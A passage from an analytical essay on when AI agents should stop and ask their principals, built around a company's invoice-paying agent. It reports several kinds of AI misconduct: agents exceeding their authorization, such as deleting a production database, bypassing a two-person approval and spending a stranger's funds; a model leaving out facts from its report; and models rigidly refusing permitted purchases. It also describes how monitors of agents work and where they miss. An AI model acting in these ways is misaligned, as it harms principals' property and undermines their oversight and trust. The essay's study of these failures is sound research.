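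Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that receives authority, so in their vocabulary the payment agent would be the principal. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before gaining access, which gives a human the opportunity to judge whether the access is needed. The owner's demand to see anything over 5,000 euros is a prescript.

The drawback of a list is that it can only describe actions in general terms. Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope is a careful modern version, with conditions on evidence, procedure and authority, yet the six oak invoices and the varnish invoice could satisfy every condition the owner would have written. If she added named suppliers and monthly totals, the list would catch the oak invoices, but the agent would also stop at every new supplier, and she would have to keep the list up to date. A list that is too short blocks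 harmless steps, such as logging in to the bank's website.

The main advantage of a list is that an ordinary program outside the model can enforce it. In the OpenAI case, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that it did. A separate program that refused any payment from an unlisted account would not have depended on that conclusion. OpenAI's response partly followed this approach by adding safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar cases.

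### Broken assumptions and competent agents

None of these signals distinguishes the mill's portal from the oak when applied to one invoice at a time. The owner foresaw neither, the invoices looked ordinary to the model, each was below her limit, and her grant permitted the agent to pay them. Only the oak broke an assumption behind the grant. This is the best argument for making a broken assumption the signal, which is close to the Restatement's rule on when an agent's authority ends.

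An agent can't use a broken assumption as a signal to stop if it can't detect the break, for example because it has never seen the loan contract. The signal also works only for actions the agent has permission to take. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's funds had no permission to do so, so there was no underlying assumption to break. An agent therefore also needs the list, so that it can check what its permission covers before checking whether that permission still holds.

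Defenders of the unfamiliarity signal reasonably reply that a grant assumes a competent agent. When the owner let the agent pay invoices, she assumed that it could read them. If it reads Georgian handwriting badly, that assumption is false for the caterer's bill, and if she had known, she would have told the agent to get a translation before paying. This fits the definition of a broken assumption, so an unfamiliar input can break one.

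This explains why unfamiliarity matters, but it also limits how much it matters. An unfamiliar input breaks the owner's assumption only if the agent is unreliable on it, which is again Guérin and colleagues' standard. The hinge-maker's strange file doesn't break the assumption if the agent can confirm the total from the delivery note. But if the model regularly misreads a very common invoice layout, the assumption fails for those invoices even though they look familiar.

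A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs is still useful in practice, because an agent applies the consent test to its own understanding of the situation, which may be mistaken. If it mistakes the note on the caterer's second bill about the bailiff for a thank-you message, it will reasonably conclude that the owner would be happy to pay the caterer. A detector that measures only how unusual the page looks does not depend on that reading, so it can still raise an alarm.

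### What each signal costs in questions

In an invented example, a larger company's agent handles 10,000 payment requests a year. Of these, 200 are unfamiliar to the model and 20 rest on a broken assumption, with 5 in both groups. The owner never considered 3,000 of the requests in as much detail as they arrived with, including all 20 that rest on a broken assumption.

Suppose a consent test recognizes 80 percent of the broken assumptions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests. It catches 16 of the 20 broken assumptions and raises about 100 false alarms among the remaining 9,980 requests, for about 116 alarms in total. If the agent also stops at every unfamiliar request, it catches all 5 of the broken assumptions among those and 12 (80 percent) of the other 15, for a total of 17. The number of alarms rises to about 310, covering all 200 unfamiliar requests and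 about 110 familiar ones. The table also gives results for a weaker consent test that recognizes only 40 percent of the broken assumptions.

| The agent stops when | Questions to the owner | Broken assumptions caught, of 20 | Questions per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is unfamiliar to the model | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| The owner never considered the request | 3,000 | 20 | 150 |
| A consent test with 80 percent sensitivity flags it | 116 | 16 | 7 |
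| Either that test flags it or it is unfamiliar | 310 | 17 | 18 |
| A consent test with 40 percent sensitivity flags it | 108 | 8 | 13 |
| Either the weaker test flags it or it is unfamiliar | 304 | 11 | 28 |

Even the weaker consent test catches more cases than the unfamiliarity alarm and prompts roughly half as many questions. A consent test with 25 percent sensitivity would catch 5, as many as the alarm. The advantage depends on a low rate of false alarms, because nearly all requests are harmless. If the stronger test wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless requests instead of 1 percent, it would prompt about 515 questions to catch its 16 cases.

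Whether to add the unfamiliarity alarm depends on the cost of a question and the cost of a missed case. Suppose each question takes 2 euros' worth of the owner's time. The alarm adds about 194 questions to the stronger consent test and catches one more case, so it is worth adding only if a missed case costs more than about 388 euros. It adds about 196 questions to the weaker test and catches three more cases, at roughly 130 euros each. The alarm is therefore more valuable when the agent is worse at judging consent.

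By the same arithmetic, an owner who fears losses as large as the oak should want to be asked about everything she never considered. This would catch three more cases than the stronger test and the alarm together, for about 2,690 more questions, or some 1,800 euros per case, and the oak put 29,400 euros at stake. But the calculation assumes that she reads the last question as carefully as the first, and 3,000 questions a year is about 12 every working day. If tiredness makes her approve more than 3 of the 20 cases, she catches fewer than she would with the combined signals, which require little more than one question a day. She would also need an agent that could identify the 3,000 requests she had never considered.

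The result therefore depends most on the sensitivity of the consent test, which is the hardest number to establish. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains the difficulty for machine-learning components used outside their intended scope. Engineers can estimate how often they will detect the causes they have listed, but they have no representative data for unlisted ones. In the paper's example, half of the out-of-scope cases arise because a vehicle has left Germany, which the system detects 99 percent of the time. With no other detection measures, the engineers can claim to detect only 49.5 percent of all out-of-scope cases.

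Suppose the company's developers can test the agent only on kinds of broken assumption that make up half of the real cases, and it recognizes 80 percent of those. That is evidence for a sensitivity of 40 percent across all real cases. The agent could match either the stronger or the weaker test in the table, and the developers would not know which until the surprises had happened.

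## Whether agents can detect a broken assumption, and what tests show

An agent can notice a broken assumption only if it has evidence of it, such as the bank balance for the varnish invoice or the shared delivery for the oak. A designer can bring such evidence into the decision by keeping a written record of what the principal relies on, having another model judge each action on her behalf, reading signs of high stakes from the agent's internal activity, or having the agent ask her.

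### Writing the assumptions down

The furniture company's owner could attach a list to her grant, with a check for each thing she relies on.

| What the owner relies on | How the agent checks it | Payments that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| One invoice covers one purchase | Add up all invoices for the same order | Invoices that name an order |
| The account ends each month above 250,000 euros | Subtract the payment from the balance | All payments near the end of a month |
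| The insurer covers forged invoices | Compare the date with the policy's expiry date | Invoices above 300 euros |

Let *S*ᵢ be the set of payments that depend on entry *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if its check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent then acts alone on

$$A = \{a \in G : c_i = 1 \text{ for every } i \text{ with } a \in S_i\}$$

where *G* is the set of actions that the grant permits. On 31 March the balance check fails for the varnish invoice, so the agent asks, however ordinary the invoice looks. The last column of the table limits the damage from a failed check. If the insurance lapses, the agent can still pay small invoices.

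A check may also return no answer, for example because the bank's website is down. If the agent treated this as a failed check, it would refer every payment to the owner during an hour's outage, but if it treated it as a pass, it might breach the loan condition. It could instead hold the payments until the website works again, if none is due before then.

Planners in other fields keep similar records. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation advised planners to identify the assumptions whose failure would force them to change the plan, and to name in advance the events that would signal that failure.

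The owner can't list the assumptions she has overlooked, but a language model that has read many accounts of split orders and recalled loans could suggest thirty possible ones when she writes the grant. She might need half an hour to say which ones matter. This would work best for assumptions that many businesses share. Some reasons for a limit never appear in any file. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes a developer who keeps a repair small because of a planned migration, which an agent could not learn from the code.

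Playtech also describes an incident that such a list might have prevented. Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon used internally, reportedly set out to fix a routine problem in one of the company's cloud services by deleting the environment and rebuilding it. The approval process required two people, but the agent bypassed it because it had inherited an engineer's broad access rights. Whoever designed the process presumably assumed that nobody with that access would act alone.

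*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of record, which lists what the user permits but not what she relies on. The study gave coding agents harmless requests in folders that contained traps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and the only copy of the company's production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords has finished the task but overstepped. For 76 scenarios, the study used two versions of the request, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had consented to.

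Removing the block made agents overstep more. The researchers ran the scenarios in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with three models. The share of runs that triggered a trap rose from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. These scenarios probably exaggerate the effect, and the researchers regard these figures as an upper bound. When they also varied other features of the tasks at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

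Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent shown the block matches its actions against the text and stops working out the boundary for itself. That is a flaw in a benchmark meant to test the agent's judgement, but an owner would welcome it for whatever her statement names. It would not help her with the loan unless the statement mentioned the loan.

### A model that stands in for the principal

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked all users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default for individual and team subscribers, a separate model makes most of these decisions for the user.

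The tool allows edits inside the project folder and steps that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The stand-in checks the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again with written reasoning, then confirms or lifts the block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not talk the stand-in into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

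It must decide whether the user authorized the action, which is close to the consent test. An action that merely serves her goal does not pass, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until she says otherwise.

Anthropic tested the stand-in on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The stand-in wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of the overreaching ones. With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The quick decision alone would miss only 6.6 percent of them but wrongly block 8.5 percent of ordinary actions.

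If these rates held for a company with 10,000 payment requests a year, 20 of which rest on a broken assumption, the full procedure would catch about 17 of the 20 and ask 57 questions. The quick decision alone would catch 19 but ask about 870. Either result would be good, but the rates may not carry over to payments. Employees had refused or later flagged all 52 of the actions in the test, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Many coding commands also look dangerous, such as one that deletes a branch, but a payment that breaches a loan condition looks like any other payment.

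In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the stand-in recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the stand-in took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated earlier approval of something similar as approval for the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

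The stand-in's limited view matters even more for broken assumptions. If it monitored the owner's payments, it would see her grant and six payments of 4,900 euros to one merchant, so it might catch the problem with the oak purchase. For the varnish, it would see only a permitted payment to a regular supplier. Even if the agent had read the loan contract and the balance, the stand-in wouldn't see them, because it never receives the results of the agent's commands.

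Anthropic has since begun to supply some facts separately. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the stand-in is now told whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there, because the same step can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it is told what work is at risk. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the changes by inserting synthetic attacks into coding sessions. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved stand-in caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Giving it the bank balance before each payment would be a similar improvement, but somebody would first have to realize that the balance matters.

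### Reading high stakes from a model's activity

A cheaper monitor looks inside the agent. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. In the simplest design, the probe averages the activations over the text into a single vector *h* and calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

where *p* is the estimated probability that the text has some property, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples.

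McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained several kinds of probe to recognize conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm. Though trained on synthetic examples, the probes also worked on realistic data of other kinds. They did about as well as medium-sized language models that judged the same texts, using roughly a millionth of the computation. The researchers suggest using a probe as a first filter and passing what it flags to a monitor that uses more computation.

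The probe's definition of high stakes depends on what the text indicates, and nothing in a varnish invoice indicates that 3 million euros are at risk. If the agent has also read the loan contract and the balance, its activations might reflect the danger, but probably only if the model has connected the documents. The probe and the agent's consent test would then depend on the same understanding, so both could fail together. The probe also doesn't measure permission. It might flag a 4,800-euro payment for a machine that the owner has ordered and is waiting for the agent to pay for.

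### How well people answer when an agent asks

An owner who understands the question is the best authority on what she wants, but she may not read it. For a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode's stand-in blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

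Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product before making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People probably take more care with their own files. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from Shavit and colleagues' warning about rubber stamps. Anthropic later found that real users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of individual requests.

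The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans contain more to object to, which must explain some of this difference, but it still gives some reason to think that people read more carefully when a question is rare and concerns the whole task. That favours asking the owner about a list of assumptions once, when she writes the grant.

Even with inattentive principals, a tool that stops to ask may overstep less. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on four coding tools. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs, and OpenHands, which asks before continuing, in 1.1 percent. Across the models they compared, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8 percent against 69.9, although the researchers left out its runs that timed out. The two tools differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The 27.7 percent figure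 may also be somewhat inflated, because when a person checked 50 of the verdicts, about a quarter of the runs counted as overstepping under the scoring rules were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

### How often agents exceed their authorization

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues present AuthorizationBench, the broadest test of whether agents stay within their authorization. They developed its 286 tasks, in ten areas from travel to healthcare, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task specifies the principal's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and one or more specific actions outside the authorization. In one case, the principal asks the agent to diagnose an error in her code and to consult an online forum. The agent uses her account to post a reply containing sensitive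 code, which she had not authorized, and then completes the task by reporting the correct solution.

The agents could always finish without overstepping, but nothing in the software prevented them from overstepping. They could also message a simulated principal, who answered questions but never volunteered a warning. The researchers ran each task on four recent models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2 percent of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent, with GLM 5.3. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent).

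Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, and in 24.3 percent of cases an agent overstepped at least once. That figure would be about 47 percent if each run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of an overstep. Particular agents therefore seem to fail repeatedly on particular tasks, so an owner whose agent meets the same situation every month may see the same failure again and again.

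In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in only one respect, one version contained malicious text meant to mislead the agent, and the other contained only ordinary pressure, such as an inconvenient procedure or a tempting item next to the right one. Agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs with the malicious text and in 23.5 percent under ordinary pressure. The difference may be due to developers training models to resist planted instructions, although the experiment didn't test that. Most situations an agent meets will be of the ordinary kind, though its owner may worry most about fraudsters.

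In another 91 pairs, the unauthorized action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or privacy, in one version but not the other. Agents took the unauthorized action in 17.9 percent of runs with harm and 20.8 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did hold back more when harm was possible. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6 percent of unauthorized runs, and a monitor that looks for high stakes would have been unlikely to flag those.

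A few of the pressures in the benchmark resemble broken assumptions. In one type of task, an old instruction still seems to apply, but the agent could discover that the circumstances behind it have changed. In another, social conventions have shifted but the instruction hasn't. Zhang and colleagues give one rate for all the ordinary pressures together, so their results don't show whether agents do better or worse on these tasks.

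### Why consulting the principal may not be the cause

Agents asked the principal something before finishing in 31.8 percent of the runs. They went outside the authorization in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. Because the agents chose when to ask, the difference is not proof that asking prevents oversteps.

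An invented example shows how the same figures could arise if asking did nothing. Suppose that half of the tasks have an obvious boundary and half have a hidden one. When the boundary is obvious, agents ask in 50 percent of runs and overstep in 10 percent. When it is hidden, they ask in 14 percent and overstep in 28 percent. Then the runs with a question overstep at a rate of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.14 \times 0.28}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.14} = 13.9\%$$

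and the runs without one at 21.4 percent, which nearly matches the published result. An adjustment for subject area would not reveal this if every area contained both sorts of task.

Many of the questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, it made contact only after its first unauthorized action. The simulated principal was also unusually helpful. It always answered, never grew tired, and had instructions to refuse every unauthorized proposal. Zhang and colleagues therefore want studies with real people before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking. A simpler first step would be to make agents ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

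### Tempting tasks and vague instructions

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present the Authorization Drift Benchmark, a set of 648 tasks from November 2026 that tempt an agent to go beyond what it is authorized to do. In one, a user wants a follow-up email that the agent can write using only the contact record it already has. An agent that drifts also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The results of permitted steps contain hints that make the next, unauthorized step seem natural, with no attacker involved.

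The researchers tested 13 models. Those that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks drifted in 43 to 61 percent of runs, while the Llama models, which completed between 27 and 63 percent, drifted in fewer than 18 percent. The low rates are partly a sign of weakness, because a model that does little has few chances to overstep. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted in 43 percent of runs and one about a tenth of its size drifted in 61 percent.

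On most tasks, the capable models did not have to drift to succeed. For 86 percent of the tasks, at least one run finished without any unauthorized step. The other 14 percent are less clear. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found that only 70 percent had a workable permitted route, so on some tasks the agents may have had little choice.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and they kept a task only if agents fell for one of its temptations in at least two of eight trial runs. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which generated scenarios adaptively to bring out overeager behaviour and found it in 19.5 percent of harmless tasks. That is close to AuthorizationBench's overall figure, but the two projects used different tasks and scoring, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

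Some oversteps begin with a vague instruction. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a company's test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such failures with 69 kinds of maintenance task, each in 32 wordings. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared one.

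When agents acted, they chose the wrong target or acted too broadly in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the model and tool. Including runs in which the agent did nothing, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. How precisely the target was named mattered most. With an exact name, 67.9 percent of the agents' actions were correct and no broader than necessary, compared with 8.6 percent when a phrase such as "the old one" fitted several candidates. Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent).

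Ji and colleagues suggest that agents asked more often about an unclear target than about high stakes because an unclear target gives them a specific question to ask. An agent that sees four old branches can ask which one to delete, but greater danger doesn't leave a detail missing from the instruction. If this is right, agents may also miss broken assumptions, which usually leave the instruction looking complete. The varnish invoice has a payee, an amount and a due date, and the grant covers it, so an agent that asks only when a detail is missing would pay it.

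The tendency to ask also depended on the tool. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs inside OpenAI's own tool and in 10.5 percent inside another tool, where it more often stopped with a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that it asks more where the tool has a built-in function for asking the user questions. If they are right, adding such a function would be an easy way to improve the owner's payment agent as well.

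### Keeping to a rule too closely

Agents can also fail by following an instruction too strictly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared language models with people in situations where a rule no longer served its purpose. In one, someone has a $10 limit to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake, and the flour costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, but the models generally refused.

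Telling the models to reason according to an ethical framework did not help, and asking them to think step by step helped only slightly. Training them on people's decisions together with the explanations brought them much closer to human judgement, including in situations unlike the training examples. Training on the decisions alone worked less well, so the explanations seem to have added information.

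An agent that can reach its principal might reasonably ask her about the extra cent, since it isn't authorized to pay more than the limit. But a model that looks only at the number and ignores what the limit is for will wrongly refuse the flour for being one cent over, and wrongly pay for the oak because each invoice is 100 euros under. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may interpret limits more sensibly.

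An agent that refuses everything would never overstep, so a benchmark also has to measure whether agents refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both count how many tasks the agents completed without overstepping. None of these benchmarks counts the harmless questions an agent asks, although those would use up the owner's attention.

### Testing familiarity and foresight separately

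The benchmarks vary the wording of a request, the kind of pressure, the possible harm and the presence of a scope statement. None of them varies the model's familiarity with a situation independently of the principal's foresight, so their results cannot show whether agents stop because a situation is unfamiliar or because the principal did not foresee it.

These tests also don't specify what the principal foresaw. The authorization boundary comes from professional norms and the simulated workplace's policy in the Authorization Drift Benchmark, and from the case on which the task is based in AuthorizationBench. The principal has an instruction and an intention, but the researchers never decided what she had considered when she gave the instruction.

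A better experiment could start from the case of the owner and her competitor. The researchers would write a background for each simulated principal that specifies what she had considered, what she relied on and what she would say if asked. They could then vary whether the same invoice has a standard or very unusual layout, whether the principal had considered the circumstances, and whether her assumption still holds, which gives eight versions of each task. Because the researchers wrote the principal's background, they would know the right answer in each version, including when a question would waste her time.

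The agent's files would have to contain enough to reveal the failed assumption, or the agent would have no way to detect it. Since few developers publish their training data, the researchers would also have to confirm that the unusual layouts are unfamiliar to the model, for instance by measuring how well it predicts them. If agents asked far more often about strange layouts than about failed assumptions, designers would know that the agents are relying on the wrong signal.

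### When an agent gains by staying silent

All these tests assume that when an agent notices something the principal has missed, telling her is in the agent's interest. Lei and Zhao's economics paper *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* studies a case in which it may not be. A financial expert knows of more possible states of the world than the investor who delegates to him, and he chooses what to tell her before she decides how much freedom to give him. He may do best by telling her only part of what he knows, or nothing. The same applies to the owner's grant, which she would have narrowed if somebody had mentioned split orders.

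Auster and Pavoni, in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, consider a principal who doesn't know all the available actions. The agent can hide an alternative from her so that she would lose more by forbidding what the agent prefers.

Suppose that the company behind the payment software earns a fee on every payment the agent makes without asking. In a simplified version of the problem, the owner could choose among three arrangements, with these invented yearly values in euros:

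| Arrangement | Value to the owner | Fees to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays every invoice below the limit | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent also adds up orders and asks about large totals | 5,000 | 900 |
| The agent asks about every invoice | 0 | 0 |

If she knows all three, she chooses the arrangement that adds up orders. If nobody tells her about that one, she compares the other two and lets the agent pay everything. The company gains 100 euros by not telling her, and she loses 2,000.

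The company gains by staying silent only because her next-best choice suits it. If she were more worried about losses and valued the first arrangement at −1,000, then without the middle option she would have the agent ask about every invoice, and the company would earn nothing. It would do better to tell her about adding up orders and collect 900.

A language model doesn't collect fees, but training may give it a similar tendency if it rewards finished tasks and asking a question often leads to delay or refusal. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test currency left the source of the money out of its report, but this is a single case and the model's motive is unknown.

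American agency law requires a human agent to disclose the material facts before asking for consent to a conflict of interest. Such a rule is hard to enforce for possibilities the principal has never thought of, because she can't notice that one is missing. The owner could instead ask her accountant, or a model from a firm that earns nothing from the payments, which assumptions to check.
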